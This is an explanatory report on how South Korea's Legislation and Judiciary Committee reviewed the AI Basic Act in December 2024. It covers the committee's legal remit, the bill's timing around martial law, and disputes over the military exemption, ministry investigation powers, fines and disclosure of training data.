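# The Legislation and Judiciary Committee's review of South Korea's AI Basic Act, December 2024

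## What the committee may review, and the bill it was sent

On 17 December 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee of South Korea's National Assembly approved the AI Basic Act, the country's first general law on artificial intelligence. The Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol on 14 December, and it passed the bill on 26 December. The law's full name is the Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of a Foundation for Trust (Act No. 20676), and it took effect on 22 January 2026.

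The Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science Committee) wrote the bill. The Legislation and Judiciary Committee (the Judiciary Committee) had the legal task of checking the bill's wording and how it fitted with other law. But its members also disagreed about military AI, the science ministry's power to investigate companies, and copyright in training data, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee*. Whether those issues were within the committee's remit depends on rules that are fairly precise on paper but much looser in practice.

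### The path of a bill

The government or any ten members of the Assembly can submit a bill. The Speaker refers it to the standing committee in charge of its subject. The Science Committee handles bills on the work of the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry). The Ministry of Government Legislation's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), a handbook on legislative work from the executive's law office, lists the steps in committee. For a new law, the committee normally waits 20 days before taking the bill up. It then hears the sponsor, a report from its expert staff and a general debate. It must hold a public hearing unless its members vote to skip it. It must also go through the text clause by clause, a step it may omit for an ordinary amendment.

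The bill goes from the subject committee to the Judiciary Committee and then to the plenary, where the whole Assembly takes the final vote. The Speaker sends the approved text to the government. The president has 15 days to either promulgate it, by publishing it in the official gazette as law, or return it with written objections, as the Korea Legislation Research Institute explains in its outline of the procedure.

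The Ministry of Government Legislation says that the plenary almost never hears an objection to a bill that a standing committee has passed, so most bills in effect become law at the committee stage. Nearly every bill has to pass through the Judiciary Committee, which is usually the last body to read the text closely, although it has no special knowledge of subjects such as energy, medicine or AI.

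### What "system and wording" covers

The Korean name for the committee's check is 체계·자구 심사, the review of system and wording. The Ministry of Government Legislation defines each half.

In reviewing a bill's *system*, the committee checks whether its content violates the Constitution, whether it conflicts with related laws or is out of balance with them, and whether its clauses contradict one another. The committee also tidies the bill's legal form. An AI bill would have a problem of system if it imposed a duty on a bank that another statute forbade the bank to carry out. In reviewing *wording*, the committee checks whether the provisions are accurate and whether the terms are suitable and uniform, so that a word means the same thing from one law to the next. An AI bill would have a problem of wording if it used "user" in one article for a bank that runs a loan-scoring model, and in another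 for the customer whose loan the model scores.

When the committee finds such a fault it votes an amendment and notifies the subject committee, which has to write the change into its own report to the plenary. The National Assembly Act sets limits around this power, mostly to do with time:

- **Article 59.** The committee may not take up a bill until five days after its referral, unless the members vote that there is an urgent and unavoidable reason. The next provision, Article 59-2, guards against the opposite problem. A bill that the chair leaves off the agenda for a further 30 days counts as tabled at the next meeting, unless the chair and the parties' lead members on the committee have agreed otherwise.
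- **Article 86(5).** The committee may not examine a bill beyond the scope of system and wording. The Assembly added this sentence in 2021.
- **Article 86(3).** If the committee has not finished within 60 days and has no good reason, the chair of the subject committee may ask the Speaker in writing to send the bill to the plenary. If a party's lead member on the subject committee objects, that committee decides by secret ballot, and the request needs three-fifths of its full membership.

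After a successful request, the Speaker still needs the agreement of the parties' floor leaders to put the bill to a vote (Article 86(4)). If they have not agreed after 30 days, the next plenary session decides by secret ballot whether to take up the bill. The Speaker can also set the Judiciary Committee a deadline. Since 2012, the Speaker has been able to do this only with the floor leaders' agreement or, after consulting them, in a natural disaster, a war or a comparable national emergency.

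Members who want to slow a bill down at this stage also cannot send it to mediation. In other committees, a third of the members can send a disputed bill to a six-person mediation panel for up to 90 days. The Act excludes bills that the Judiciary Committee is reviewing for system and wording from this procedure, presumably because such a review should leave nothing to mediate.

### Why the Assembly wrote the limit down in 2021

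The review is much older than the limit on it. In January 2026 the National Assembly Research Service, the legislature's research office, published a history of the review, which The Asia Business Daily summarised in *The National Assembly Legislation and Judiciary Committee as a "Villain"*. The committee dates from 1951, when the plenary did most of the legislative work and the check on system and wording served to shorten its debates. Later the Assembly moved that work into standing committees. Bills from every other committee then had to pass the same modest check before the final vote, so the Judiciary Committee could in effect decide whether they went any further.

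Two complaints followed, the first about delay. The Research Service counted 23 bills that subject committees pulled out of the Judiciary Committee and sent to the plenary without that committee's review. Those bills had waited an average of 216 days, and as long as 720. Another 59 were still there when the Assembly's term ended, after an average wait of 505 days.

The other complaint was that the committee rewrote policy. During the 20th National Assembly (2016–2020), a subject committee approved a rule requiring gender diversity on corporate boards, and the Judiciary Committee turned the requirement into a recommendation. After a public argument, the plenary restored the original version.

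Both complaints appear among the reasons for the 2021 amendment that Oh reported in *'National Assembly Act Amendment Bill' Passed in Plenary Session on 31st*. The amendment cut the Judiciary Committee's time from 120 days to 60 and explicitly banned it from reviewing substance. The floor leaders of the two largest parties, the Democratic Party and the People Power Party, agreed to these limits in July 2021 as part of a deal to settle their dispute over committee chairs. Koo's *The Legislation Committee to Block 'Rooftop Structures, Foot-Dragging, and Senate-Style'* describes a stronger proposal, a bill from the Democratic Party's Han Byung-do that would have let a simple majority of the subject committee call for a plenary vote after 50 days. Other members wanted to abolish the review altogether.

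The plenary passed the compromise on 31 August 2021 by 198 votes to 21, with 16 abstentions. The same day, the civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy (PSPD) complained in *국회는 법사위 체계자구심사권 폐지 논의 이어가야* (2021) that the Assembly had not even tabled the bills to abolish the committee's review power and that the committee could go on misusing it.

The group had a point. In December 2025, four years after the ban took effect, the Judiciary Committee received a Science Committee bill on false and manipulated information online. The Judiciary Committee made the sanctions harsher, extending them to a prohibition on distributing such material. The plenary discarded that version and passed the Science Committee's text. So the ban did not stop the Judiciary Committee from changing policy, and a political vote in the plenary reversed the change. An academic article on the review, *국회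 법제사법위원회의 체계·자구 심사권에 대한 고찰*, observes that parties protest against the review's political use while they govern and tolerate it in opposition.

The ban can also be read in two ways. In the Ministry of Government Legislation's paraphrase, the committee may not *examine* a bill beyond its system and wording, while PSPD described the same provision as a ban on *amending* a bill for other reasons. Rewriting a clause for policy reasons would break the rule on either reading, but debating policy without changing the text would break it only on the ministry's.

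### Nineteen bills into one

The Science Committee sent a committee alternative (대안), a single bill that a committee proposes in place of several bills on the same matter. The Ministry of Government Legislation gives the example of one government bill and three members' bills to amend the Road Traffic Act. The responsible committee can merge the four into one text, with its chair as the formal proposer. The committee then votes not to put the originals to the plenary, and each lapses for good unless 30 members ask for it within seven days of the report to the plenary, not counting recesses.

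An alternative must keep the general purpose of the bills it is based on, but the committee drafting it may completely revise their content or restructure it entirely. Because that committee has already considered the matter, the Speaker does not refer the new bill back to it, and the bill goes next to the Judiciary Committee.

The first bill for a basic law on AI reached the Assembly in July 2020, and the debate lasted more than four years, according to the Ministry of Science and ICT's press release on the final vote, *인공지능 시대의 새로운 서막* (2024). The Assembly elected in April 2024 started over. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024) lists, by lead sponsor, the 19 bills merged into the alternative. Five came from the People Power Party, then the ruling party, twelve came from opposition members, and two, under the names of Cho Seung-lae and Lee In-seon, were joint bills of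 the two sides. The Science Committee approved the merged text unanimously, according to the law firm Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Neither side therefore came to the Judiciary Committee opposed to the bill, and members of both said they wanted it enacted quickly.

The bill combines industrial policy with a fairly light set of duties. It gives a statutory basis to an AI safety institute and to a national AI committee, which the president chairs and in which private members hold the majority. An amendment in force since January 2026 has renamed the committee the National AI Strategy Committee. The science ministry draws up a national plan every three years and supports research, training data, data centres, small firms and start-ups. The duties apply mainly to two kinds of system, high-impact AI and generative AI. High-impact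 AI may significantly affect or endanger human life, physical safety or fundamental rights in one of the areas that the Act lists. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), shows ten areas, including medical devices, hiring and loan decisions, and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. The executive can add others by Presidential Decree, a regulation that fills in details a law leaves open. Companies that supply high-impact AI must manage risks, be able to explain how the system works and keep it under human supervision. Companies that supply generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, must tell users in advance that AI is being used and label the output. Very large models are subject to separate safety duties, and large foreign suppliers must appoint a representative in Korea. The maximum fine is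 30 million won, and unlike the European Union's AI Act, the law bans no type of AI outright.

### Telling a legal objection from a political one

The definitions above suggest a rough test for members' objections to this bill. An objection belongs to the review of system and wording if it could be settled by comparing the clause with the Constitution, another statute or another article of the same bill. If the answer depends on what the state ought to do about AI, the objection reopens a choice that the Science Committee had already made.

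The committee may consider whether penalties are balanced between laws, so a member can point out that a related law punishes the same conduct half as severely. Whether 30 million won is too much for a start-up is a policy question outside the committee's remit. Even a small edit can change policy. The change to the rule on company boards concerned only whether a firm *must* do something, but it reversed the policy. Proposals for a new duty nearly always fall outside the remit, unless the bill would contradict itself or another law without that duty.

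Clauses that leave matters to a Presidential Decree are harder to classify as questions of constitutionality or policy, and the AI Basic Act has many of them, including the exemption for defence and national security in Article 4. The Korea Legislation Research Institute notes that subordinate rules may cover only what an Act delegates or what its enforcement requires. A member can therefore ask, as a question of constitutionality, whether a clause delegates so much that the executive ends up writing the rule. The member's real aim may be to bring military AI under the law, which is a question of policy, and the member can raise both questions in one sentence.

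One member complained that the investigation power in Article 40 of the alternative was not in the earlier bills. That complaint concerns how the Science Committee drafted the bill. An alternative may completely rewrite the bills it is based on, so a new clause is not in itself a defect of system or wording. The member would still have to show that the clause conflicts with another law.

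## When the bill was taken up, and what text was approved

The two main parties settled their differences over the bill before it reached the Judiciary Committee. Their policy chiefs agreed on an AI Basic Act on 13 November 2024, and a Science Committee subcommittee passed the merged text on 21 November, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*. The subcommittee left out a category of "prohibited AI" because companies feared over-regulation. The full Science Committee approved the bill on 26 November. Asia Business Daily's *Science and ICT Committee Approves AI Basic Act* reported that the plenary was expected to pass it as early as 28 November, but the plenary did not pass it until 26 December.

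| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since the Science Committee's vote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 November | The Science Committee approves the merged bill | 0 |
| 28 November | Earliest date on which the press expects a plenary vote | 2 |
| 3 December | President Yoon declares martial law | 7 |
| 11 December | The science minister appeals for quick passage | 15 |
| 14 December | The Assembly impeaches Yoon | 18 |
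| 17 December | The Judiciary Committee approves the bill | 21 |
| 26 December | The plenary passes the bill | 30 |

Yulchon and DataGuidance's *South Korea* both give 17 December as the date of the Judiciary Committee's approval. Some trackers of AI legislation confuse the Judiciary Committee with the Science Committee and give 17 December as the date of the latter's approval.

### How much of the delay martial law explains

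A plenary vote on 28 November was never very realistic, because the Judiciary Committee must normally wait five days after referral before taking up a bill. Press accounts do not give the referral date, but it cannot have been earlier than 26 November, when the Science Committee finished. Even if the bill was referred that day, the Judiciary Committee could not have taken it up until about Monday 2 December without a finding of urgency, and none of the coverage mentions one.

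The AI bill's next chances were the plenary sittings planned for 2 and 4 December. Shin & Kim (2024) printed the Assembly's provisional timetable in a weekly bulletin dated 2 December, the day before martial law. The Judiciary Committee planned to consider requests for audits on 3 December and to open debate on 5 December on bills in its own field, which includes the courts and the prosecution service. A subcommittee would continue that work on 6 December. The timetable had no slot for other committees' bills, so the AI bill was already likely to miss both sittings.

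These timetables are not firm evidence, however. Shin & Kim's bulletin of 16 December lists no Judiciary Committee meeting for that week, yet the committee met the next morning and approved the bill. The listing of 2 December is somewhat better evidence because it shows the committee's meetings and what each was for, but the chair could still have added the AI bill at short notice.

Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December, and the Assembly voted within hours to end it. On 11 December the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told reporters that the country needed the bill quickly and that it would soon be final once the Judiciary Committee had dealt with it. Asia Business Daily's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024), which reported his remarks, attributed the delay to martial law and called passage within the year uncertain.

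That explanation fits only the later part of the delay. The Assembly's regular session ended on 10 December. If there had been no martial law and the Judiciary Committee had cleared the bill in time for that last day, the plenary would have passed it 16 days earlier than it did. Martial law would then account for a little over half of the four weeks between 28 November and the actual vote. The share would be smaller if the committee had meant to leave the bill for an extra session later in December anyway, which is quite possible.

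The committee approved the bill quickly by its own standards. If the bill was referred on 26 November, approval took 21 of the 60 days allowed, whereas some earlier bills had waited many months.

### The committee's other business

The Judiciary Committee approved the AI bill on 17 December 2024, three days after the Assembly impeached President Yoon. The committee's chair, Jung Chung-rae of the Democratic Party, was also preparing the case against Yoon at the time, because under the Constitutional Court Act the chair acts as prosecutor in an impeachment trial.

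On 12 December the Assembly impeached the justice minister, Park Sung-jae, and the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, over their part in martial law. It also passed laws appointing two special prosecutors, one to investigate the declaration of martial law and the other to investigate alleged stock manipulation involving Yoon's wife (JURIST, *South Korea parliament approves impeachment motions against Justice Minister and Police Chief*). Special prosecutor bills fall under the Judiciary Committee, so they competed with the AI bill for its members' time.

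Scheduling seems to have delayed the AI bill more than disagreement over AI did, judging by the other bills that passed with it. The Science Committee had approved two other bills on 26 November: a repeal of the law limiting mobile phone subsidies, and a Digital Inclusion Act on access to information technology. The Judiciary Committee passed the repeal on the same day as the AI bill. The plenary passed the AI bill and both of these bills on 26 December, along with an amendment to the telecommunications law, as Shin & Kim noted.

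The parties agreed more on some of these measures than on others. In November, People Power Party lawmaker Park Chung-kwon had complained that new rules accompanying the subsidy repeal were stricter than the ones being abolished. The repeal still passed the Judiciary Committee and the plenary on the same dates as the AI bill.

### Why both parties wanted the bill

The Democratic Party, then in opposition, held 170 of the Assembly's 300 seats, and its members chaired both the Science Committee and the Judiciary Committee. The ruling People Power Party held 108 seats. The opposition could therefore have passed an AI law without the ruling party's votes, but agreeing on a bill avoided the risk of a veto by President Yoon, who had returned more than 20 bills to the Assembly. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the members voting.

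Both sides also had practical reasons to hurry. An earlier attempt had lapsed when the previous Assembly ended in May 2024, after talk of a last-minute deal, and the European Union had meanwhile adopted its own AI law. Democratic Party member Jo Incheol, who sponsored one of the merged bills, argued that the government had no legal basis for supporting or regulating the industry while global competition intensified. Jo represents a district in Gwangju, a centre for AI investment, and Asia Business Daily's *Jo Incheol* reports the hope that the law would help the city. The science minister argued similarly but put more weight on removing uncertainty for companies and attracting investment.

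The crisis may have made the parties more willing to agree. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of digital-rights groups, writes that the parties passed the law under the slogan of "cooperation for people's livelihood" and that only civil society organisations criticised it. APC is hardly neutral about that criticism, but the vote supports its account of the parties. Andrews reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* that 260 of 264 members voted in favour.

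Industry's reaction on 17 December was favourable but conditional. Asia Business Daily's *Only the National Assembly Plenary Session Remains for the 'AI Basic Act'* reported that companies welcomed an end to uncertainty. One industry official said there was little dispute because the bill contained only basic provisions, and that companies would object if later policies turned them into regulation. Kim Dong-hwan, who runs the AI start-up FortyTwoMaru, wanted the bill passed quickly, with copyright, portrait rights and the right to train on data dealt with afterwards. An official at another start-up asked for national standards for checking reliability, with a certification scheme alongside companies' own tests. These are only three people, at least two of them from start-ups, but their comments show that support for the bill depended partly on how much it left undecided.

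The press still expected the plenary vote on 30 December, but it took place on 26 December. Asia Business Daily's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed* takes its title from a comment that day by Yoo, who also promised to write the subordinate rules quickly. The bill reached the acting president, Choi Sang-mok, on 10 January 2025. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer, told Andrews that there was no reason for a veto and that vetoes were unusual. Yoon's veto record contradicts the second claim, but Min was right about the outcome, and the government promulgated the Act on 21 January.

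### What wording changed

The full Judiciary Committee debated and approved the bill in a single morning. It did not send the bill to a subcommittee, although it can do so when members disagree. At the meeting, members of both parties raised objections, and Yoo answered several by promising that later legislation could address them. The Asia Business Daily reports the approval without mentioning a vote count or any amendment.

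The committee may still have changed the text. It often makes small corrections to other committees' bills, and a newspaper would have little reason to report a changed grammatical particle or a standardised term. Three official documents would show whether it did so here: the minutes, the review report by the committee's expert staff, and the Assembly's bill record, which marks a bill as passed in its original form (원안가결) or passed with amendments (수정가결). Without them, it is impossible to tell which happened or to list any changes.

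Article numbers are a partial check on whether the committee added or removed articles. On 17 December The Asia Business Daily placed the exemption for defence and national security in Article 4(2) and the science ministry's investigation power in Article 40, and the promulgated Act has both in the same places. Article 4 is still the article on scope in the Korea Legislation Research Institute's translation. Inserting or removing an article between the two would normally have changed the later number.

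However, this check would not catch an insertion and a deletion that cancelled each other out, or any edit inside an article. It also works only if the newspaper used the text as the Science Committee had sent it, not a version the Judiciary Committee had already corrected.

Summaries of the bill from before and after the review agree on its main contents, but they are too loose to show whether the wording changed. For example, on 30 December Shin & Kim published two notes on the law that the plenary had just passed. The firm wrote in one that the science minister *must* draw up the three-year plan, and in the other that the minister *may*. The enacted text was the same, so the difference comes from the summaries.

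The evidence is better on the disputed points. The exemption and the investigation power both survived. The culture ministry's request for disclosure of training data did not lead to a new duty in the final law, as Min told Andrews. The committee may have made small corrections, but it did not adopt the main policy changes that members and officials raised that morning.

There were arguably still problems for a review of system to address. A Korean law journal article, *Why Korea's AI Framework Act Requires Amendment Before Implementation*, argues that the Act has one ministry apply the same duties to every kind of high-impact AI, alongside the rules that already govern each sector. A bank that uses AI to decide on loans, for instance, may also have to follow the rules on automated decisions in the Personal Information Protection Act and those on automated assessment in the Credit Information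 Act. The article warns of a fourth set of rules if the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, got its own law to protect AI users.

Part of that criticism concerns policy. The article favored having each ministry adapt its existing rules instead, a choice that belonged to the Science Committee. Overlapping duties do not necessarily conflict, since a bank can often comply with several laws at once. But the Judiciary Committee was entitled to ask whether these duties did, and the newspaper accounts of 17 December do not report any member asking.

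## Objections to the military exemption and the power to investigate

Article 4(2) exempts AI from the AI Basic Act if it is developed and used *only* for defence or national security (목적으로만 in the Korean text) and a Presidential Decree specifies it as exempt. The Asia Business Daily left out "only" when it paraphrased the clause in its report on the committee's meeting, which makes the exemption look wider than it is. The word matters because armies and intelligence services use plenty of AI that also has civilian customers. On a literal reading, a translation model sold to both banks and the army stays under the Act.

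Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party objected to letting the executive define the exemption by decree, which he told the committee "means broadly excluding everything". He cited reports that lawmakers' locations had been tracked during martial law two weeks earlier and asked whether the exemption could allow AI to be used that way. He also asked whether anyone had considered other safeguards and suggested treating defence AI as high-impact AI.

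Yoo, the science minister, gave much the same answer to these objections, saying that the AI Basic Act should go ahead as a basic law and that defence could have its own law if needed. In the newspaper's account, he did not say what the decree would exempt.

Even without the exemption, the Act would probably have done little about the case Kim had in mind. It does not ban any use of AI. In CSET's translation, its list of high-impact areas includes biometric analysis for criminal investigations but not location tracking. Even if the tracking software had counted as high-impact, its supplier would have had to manage risks and keep people in charge of it. Whether the state may track a politician's phone depends mainly on other laws, such as those on communications secrecy and location data, which Article 4(2) leaves in force.

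Kim's suggestion to add defence to the list of high-impact areas would not have affected exempt systems unless the Assembly also narrowed the exemption, because exempt systems are outside the whole Act, including the high-impact rules. The Assembly did not need to amend the bill to cover military AI that did not qualify for the exemption, because the executive can add areas by decree.

### What the Assembly may leave to a decree

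Kim's complaint about the decree raised a proper legal question. Article 75 of the Constitution allows the president to issue decrees on matters that an Act delegates, provided the Act defines their scope specifically. Under the Constitutional Court's foreseeability test, someone who reads the Act as a whole must be able to predict the outline of the decree. The Court requires more precision in the Act when the decree will punish people or restrict their rights, and less when the decree confers a benefit or the subject changes too fast for the Assembly to keep up.

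The Assembly must also decide the essential questions itself when fundamental rights are at stake. In 1999 the Court held that the Assembly could not let the public broadcaster's board set the television licence fee.

The decree can exempt only AI used solely for defence or national security, so Kim's claim that it could exclude everything is wrong if taken literally. It could not exempt a bank's loan-scoring model, for example. Without a decree, nothing would be exempt.

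The objection is stronger when narrowed to the Act's failure to define national security. Someone reading Article 4(2) can predict that the decree will cover weapons, but not whether it will cover software that police use against suspected spies, or who decides that a system serves only national security. An agency that wanted to avoid the Act would have a reason to describe its work as serving only national security.

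The clause would still probably survive a challenge, because it relieves developers of duties and punishes nobody, and because military technology changes quickly. The best counterargument is that people affected by exempt AI lose the protections the Act gives everyone else, including the right to an explanation, so the Assembly itself should have decided which AI is exempt.

The Judiciary Committee could have addressed that argument within its remit by asking for a definition of national security or a list of the agencies concerned. Whether defence AI should be subject to the duties for high-impact AI was a policy question, and Kim's own party had voted in the Science Committee for the merged bill, including the exemption.

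### Civil society's case against the exemption

Korean civil society groups had raised both of Kim's concerns about seven weeks earlier. Four of them, including the digital-rights group Jinbonet and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, reviewed 11 of the 19 bills in *인공지능 법안에 대한 시민사회 의견서* (2024), an opinion dated 31 October. They complained that the bills' lists of high-risk AI left out systems that the military or intelligence agencies use for espionage, counter-espionage and weapons. They also criticised a bill by Kwon Chil-seung because it left the definitions of banned and high-risk AI entirely to a decree.

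The groups presented military AI as one of several areas that the European Union's AI Act and an American executive order treated as risky. But the EU's law also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the European comparison does not work for military AI. The EU did have a reason for its exemption that South Korea lacked. EU member states keep responsibility for their own national security, while South Korea's Assembly makes law for the army and the intelligence service as well as for companies.

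The Science Committee added the defence exemption while merging the 11 AI bills, according to *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a report by Jinbonet and the Institute for Digital Rights. The October opinion fits this account, since it does not mention such an exemption in any of the bills. The committee held its public hearing on the bills on 24 September 2024 and settled the merged text after only two subcommittee meetings. If the exemption first appeared in the merged text, nobody at the hearing could have commented on it.

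Chang and colleagues call the exemption a "toxic provision" and write that the National Intelligence Service asked for it, but they cite no document for this. They say such a request would worry them because of the agency's history of human rights violations and political interference and the military's part in martial law. Jinbonet's president used a similar phrase, "toxic clause", in the article that APC published. The two criticisms are hardly independent, since Jinbonet co-wrote Chang and colleagues' report and APC supported it.

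Their best argument against Yoo's answer is that the Assembly could have left room for a defence law without an exemption, by covering defence AI in this Act and letting a special law replace those rules later. Article 5 supports this argument. It already makes the Act give way to special provisions in other statutes, so a future defence law would have taken priority anyway. Yoo's approach leaves exempt military AI without rules under the Act until a defence law is passed, and it sets no deadline for passing one.

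The groups had also drafted their own complete AI bill. Kim Nam-geun of the Democratic Party introduced it as a legislative petition on 3 December 2024, a week after the Science Committee approved the text of the AI Basic Act.

Businesses could instead object that the exemption is too narrow. Asia Economy's January 2025 column *AI Basic Act... Time to Move Beyond Regulation* criticised the Act for making exceptions only for the state and the defence industry, and called for more freedom and preparation time for other companies.

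### Defence AI since the vote

The government published a first draft of the enforcement decree in September 2025 and opened a 40-day public comment period on 12 November (Lee 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). The decree, No. 36053, took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026. It has to define exactly what is exempt, as Kim had asked, but public discussion has concentrated on companies. The law firm DLA Piper's guide, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, explains the decree's rules on labelling and on confirming that a system is high-impact, but does not describe the exempt category.

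The executive could have partly addressed Kim's objection by using its power to add high-impact areas to cover military AI outside the exemption. The November draft added no areas, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which also reports criticism that the draft left surveillance AI out of the high-risk rules.

No separate law on defence AI appears to have followed by late 2026. The government has meanwhile promoted military AI. The national action plan that the Ministry of Science and ICT and the National AI Strategy Committee issued in February 2026 lists AI-based defence among twelve strategic areas. The defence ministry created a post of assistant minister for AI and advanced technology, and in early 2026 it proposed an amendment to the defence acquisition decree to give the holder a seat on the committee that oversees arms programmes. These changes may put a senior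 official in charge of military AI, but they do not give people affected by it any of the rights that the Act gives to others.

### Park Jun-tae's objection to Article 40

Exempt AI also falls outside Article 40, the clause that lets the science ministry investigate suspected violations. Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party raised a different objection to this clause, saying that the fact-finding investigation was not in the earlier bills and that adding material missing from the original text was not a desirable way to legislate. The Asia Business Daily does not report a reply from Yoo.

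Park seems to have been right about the bills. Chang and colleagues list the power to investigate and issue corrective orders as one difference between the final Act and Jung Jeom-sik's bill, which was in effect the government's proposal. They say every People Power Party member had signed Jung's bill.

The October opinion also found no penalties for breaching the duties on high-risk AI in the other bills it covers. Most of the bills punished only leaks of official secrets. Two also punished misuse of the name "AI Policy Center", and Kwon's punished breaches of its ban on certain AI. Bills by Jo Incheol, Han Min-su and Kim Woo-young let the minister recommend that a company comply. The groups welcomed this power but thought it weak without a penalty.

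The provision closest to Article 40 was in Hwang Hee's AI liability bill, which would have given users of high-risk AI the right to ask a company for relevant materials and, if it refused, to request an order for their release. That process would have started with a user's claim, whereas under Article 40 the ministry can act on its own suspicion. The opinion did not cover eight of the 19 bills, so Park's statement is well supported for 11 bills and only likely to be true for the rest.

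Park would have had a better argument if he had compared Article 40 with the Framework Act on Administrative Investigations, the general law on official inspections, since a new clause in a committee alternative is not a legal defect in itself. The Framework Act limits inspections to the minimum necessary and requires a basis in legislation for any that do not rely on voluntary cooperation. A member of the Judiciary Committee could properly have asked whether Article 40 was consistent with it. The Act's requirement for a legislative basis is also why the Science Committee needed a clause of this kind. Without one, the ministry would have had to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

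Park still had a fair political complaint. Companies that had read the bills before the September hearing would have expected recommendations at worst, but the merged bill exposed them to inspections and orders.

### From a suspicion to a fine

The ministry can begin an investigation when it learns of a possible violation or when somebody reports one. It may then require the company to submit materials, or send officials to investigate. If it confirms a violation, it may order the company to stop or correct the conduct. A company that disobeys the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about US$20,000.

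The power does not extend to every duty in the Act. DLA Piper lists the ones it covers, and separately the duties whose breach can lead straight to a fine:

| Duty | Investigation under Article 40? | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users in advance that a service uses high-impact or generative AI (Article 31(1)) | Not listed | On breach |
| Label generative AI output (Article 31(2)) | Yes | After disobeying an order |
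| Label realistic synthetic content, such as deepfakes (Article 31(3)) | Yes | After disobeying an order |
| Manage the risks of very large models and report on the measures (Article 32) | Yes | After disobeying an order |
| Take safety measures for high-impact AI (Article 34(1)) | Yes | After disobeying an order |
| Appoint a representative in Korea (a duty of large foreign suppliers) | Not listed | On breach |

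A company can be fined at once for failing to tell users about its hiring software. Having no risk management for that software seems worse, but the company pays no fine for this under the Act if it complies when the ministry orders it to. Refusing to hand over documents is not grounds for a fine either, although the ministry could still issue an order based on other evidence.

Lee discusses a case from January 2026, when Grok, the AI model of the American company xAI, could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. She notes that the Act would require only a label on such images and would not protect the person in the picture. If xAI left off the label, the ministry would have to investigate and order the company to add one, and could fine it only if it ignored the order. Other Korean laws punish making sexual deepfakes much more severely, with up to seven years in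 prison.

Article 40 grants a modest power, but the Act's main safety duties depend on it. Deleting it, as Park's argument implied, would have left no fine for breaching the duties on high-impact AI and very large models. That would have returned the bill roughly to the position the civil society groups had criticised in October. Chang and colleagues count the investigation power among the Act's improvements but consider the penalties inadequate.

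### Fines on hold

Critics soon turned from the origin of Article 40 to its limits. On 25 February 2025 the Korean AI Law Society formed a 65-expert committee to study amendments to the Act, and assigned one of its five subcommittees to work on "rationalizing" investigations and sanctions, according to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*. A senior science ministry official told the newspaper that the government had chosen to enact the law first and supplement it later with amendments or decrees. Yoo had told Kim something similar about defence.

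The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, made more specific proposals in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025). It criticised the Act's regulatory side but asked for limits on Article 40, not its repeal. It wanted the decree to state which data the ministry may request, from whom and for what purpose. It also wanted the rules to protect trade secrets and to restrict requests to what officials strictly need to check compliance, such as a company's risk management records. Finally, ITIF proposed a period in which companies would receive warnings or guidance before any fine.

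The government adopted the idea of a delay, and in November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. Asia Economy reported that the ministry would also open a support centre to advise companies and would use their feedback in later guidelines. Lee cites a December 2025 survey of 101 AI start-ups in which 98% said they did not feel prepared to comply.

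The grace period is an enforcement policy and does not remove Article 40 from the statute. The ministry's legal power to demand materials and order corrections took effect on 22 January 2026, but a company that disobeys an order during the grace period faces no fine.

Lee notes that one lawmaker proposed postponing the Act until January 2029. According to MLex's *AI law revision may not proceed quickly*, a ruling party lawmaker said that a bill to delay the regulatory provisions was unlikely to be reviewed soon. The Act took effect on schedule.

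The Assembly amended the Act before it took effect, in a bill passed on 31 December 2025. DLA Piper's summary of the changes mentions research institutes and a definition of training data, but not the defence exemption or the investigation power. The firm's guide, which covers changes up to July 2026, describes Article 40 much as Chang and colleagues did in early 2025.

The grace period without fines lasts at least until 22 January 2027. In July 2026, Lee argued against a possible further extension and proposed phasing in enforcement with higher fines instead. She doubts that a fine of 30 million won would matter to most medium-sized or large companies. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is 35 million euros or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

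## The culture ministry's request for disclosure of training data

The copyright objection came from the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism (the culture ministry). Jeong Hyang-mi, head of its copyright bureau, asked for the bill to require developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data, meaning the text, images and other material from which a model learns. Jeong wanted the requirement in the bill's transparency article, according to The Asia Business Daily, and limited the request to AI related to creative work.

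Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called the addition unacceptable and unnecessary. Science minister Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and acting president, had already settled the matter that morning.

### What the transparency article required

Article 31 deals with informing users, through duties to notify them and label AI output. Paragraph 4, where Jeong wanted the new duty, leaves the methods and exceptions to a Presidential Decree. The article mentions creative work only to make labelling easier. For example, a film-maker's supplier can mark a synthetic scene without spoiling the viewing.

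These rules do not help a novelist find out whether a company trained a chatbot on her books. Jeong's proposal would have required developers to keep records of what they collected and publish some version of those records, giving the novelist a list to search.

Other articles of the bill address training data. Article 34 requires suppliers of high-impact AI to be ready to outline the data they used, as far as is technically possible. That covers a bank's loan-scoring model but generally not a chatbot that writes stories. Article 15 directs the science ministry to promote the supply of training data, which mainly helps developers.

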